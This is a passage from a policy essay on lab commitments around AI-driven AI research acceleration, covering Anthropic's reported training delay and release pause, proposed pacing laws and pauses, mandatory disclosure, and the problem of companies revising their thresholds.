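On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, and had set up more secure computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is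 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The threshold may not have caused the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in a prospectus filed on 26 October, two weeks before it declared it had met the threshold. Anthropic's staff may have expected to meet the threshold, or they may have decided to delay for other reasons. So this case shows that a company can slow down around the time it reaches a milestone, but not that an if-then commitment made it do so.

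Pausing public releases can reduce misuse by customers, but it does little to slow research inside the company, because staff can still use the unreleased models to build better ones. It also hides some of that progress from outsiders who judge it by public models.

Another measure does apply to internal research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model meanwhile. At the recent pace of about 29 index points a year, two weeks of progress is about one point, so the rule is unlikely to slow research much. It could still give staff time to find a dangerous flaw before they use the model to build its successor.

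Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume and which research counts as safety work. Legal liability for false statements in a prospectus makes it more believable that the company postponed something, but not that the delay is as long as it claims. Outside evaluators could answer much of this objection if they had access to training schedules and records of model use.

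### Calls to slow the whole industry

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals without making the world much safer. By June 2026, Anthropic had promised to slow down only if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches author said the company would never have to keep this promise, because one rival would always refuse. The November delay did not depend on rivals, but it lasted only six weeks. Mathur reports that Amodei still considers this substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

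In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. If he is right, much of the possible loss is preventable, and a given forecast justifies more spending on safety. Mathur lists five elements of the law he proposes: compulsory risk assessments, independent tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, limits on recursive self-improvement, and ways to control the pace of development. Regulators could block internal training and use as well as public releases. According to Tech Trenches, companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next.

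That waiting period would affect research much more than Anthropic's 14 days. If a company trained a new frontier model every 60 days and had to wait 60 days before using each one, its researchers would always be one model behind. The feedback loop would still run, but each improvement would take longer to contribute to the next.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects to Amodei's assumption that good management and moderate caution can make the risks small. He thinks the assumption mostly holds for today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but that Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence. He adds that by racing to build advanced AI to set an example, Anthropic encourages other companies to race.

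Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly because of timing. They don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they believe that if one arrives in 2027, using it to improve itself would leave people in a very bad position. They also expect that China could probably steal its training method.

A forecaster who expects that researcher to arrive in the 2030s could accept all these concerns and still prefer a slower response. Stopping every laboratory for a year would cost far more than requiring better tests, so only a higher probability of disaster or a larger preventable loss would justify it. A pause might also prevent less harm than its supporters expect if some developers ignored it. If all developers complied, though, it could give governments time to check a milestone they couldn't check while research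 continued.

### Legal duties to report

Disclosure is less disruptive than a pause, and it is useful whichever forecast is right. When CSET published its workshop report in January 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already required some transparency about frontier models. But Toner and colleagues write in the report that these measures did little to reveal how far AI had taken over AI research. They add that the EU's AI Act may not cover models that companies use internally outside the EU.

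Securities law filled part of the gap in Anthropic's case. To sell shares, the company had to tell investors about serious risks, and its filings contained dated statements about both the threshold and the training delay. But this requirement covers only companies that sell shares to the public, and it is meant to protect people from bad investments, not from AI. If an internal milestone increased profits but endangered outsiders, a company might present it in a prospectus mainly as good news.

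Toner and colleagues describe a possible system in which the government receives detailed confidential figures and the public receives a summary. This would address some of the commercial objections that led Anthropic to redact METR's assessment. Toner and colleagues also suggest protecting employees who report dangerous but legal activities, since most whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct.

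Compulsory reporting has drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already shared useful information informally, and that a strict law could lead company lawyers to restrict what staff say. A legal list of indicators could also go out of date. If a law had required companies to report the share of code written by AI, that figure would have become much less informative as it approached 100%. Letting a regulator update the list each year could reduce this problem.

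### When a threshold moves

Companies often revise their thresholds as models approach them. Since 2024, Anthropic has changed both the kind of research ability it watches for and how it measures acceleration. Some changes are improvements, because early definitions were vague and nobody knew which tests would work. But a company that finds a threshold inconvenient can raise it, measure acceleration against a faster baseline, or keep the threshold's wording and weaken the response it is supposed to trigger.

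Moving a threshold makes the company's reports less informative. In the official's original example, the company reported a real milestone 90% of the time. Suppose it can now redefine the milestone when a report would be awkward, and so reports a real one only 50% of the time. It still issues a false report 30% of the time. A report then raises the forecast from 20% to only about 24%.

The bigger loss is that the lack of a report is no longer very reassuring. Before the change, it would have lowered the official's forecast from 20% to 10%. Now it lowers the forecast only to about 17%. A company that can move its threshold therefore can't expect outsiders to worry less just because it hasn't announced a crossing.

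It would help if the company published every old version of a threshold beside the new one and stated whether current models would cross each version. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company should explain why the original response is no longer necessary. Outsiders can then judge whether the company changed the threshold because it learned something about the danger or because it found the commitment too burdensome.
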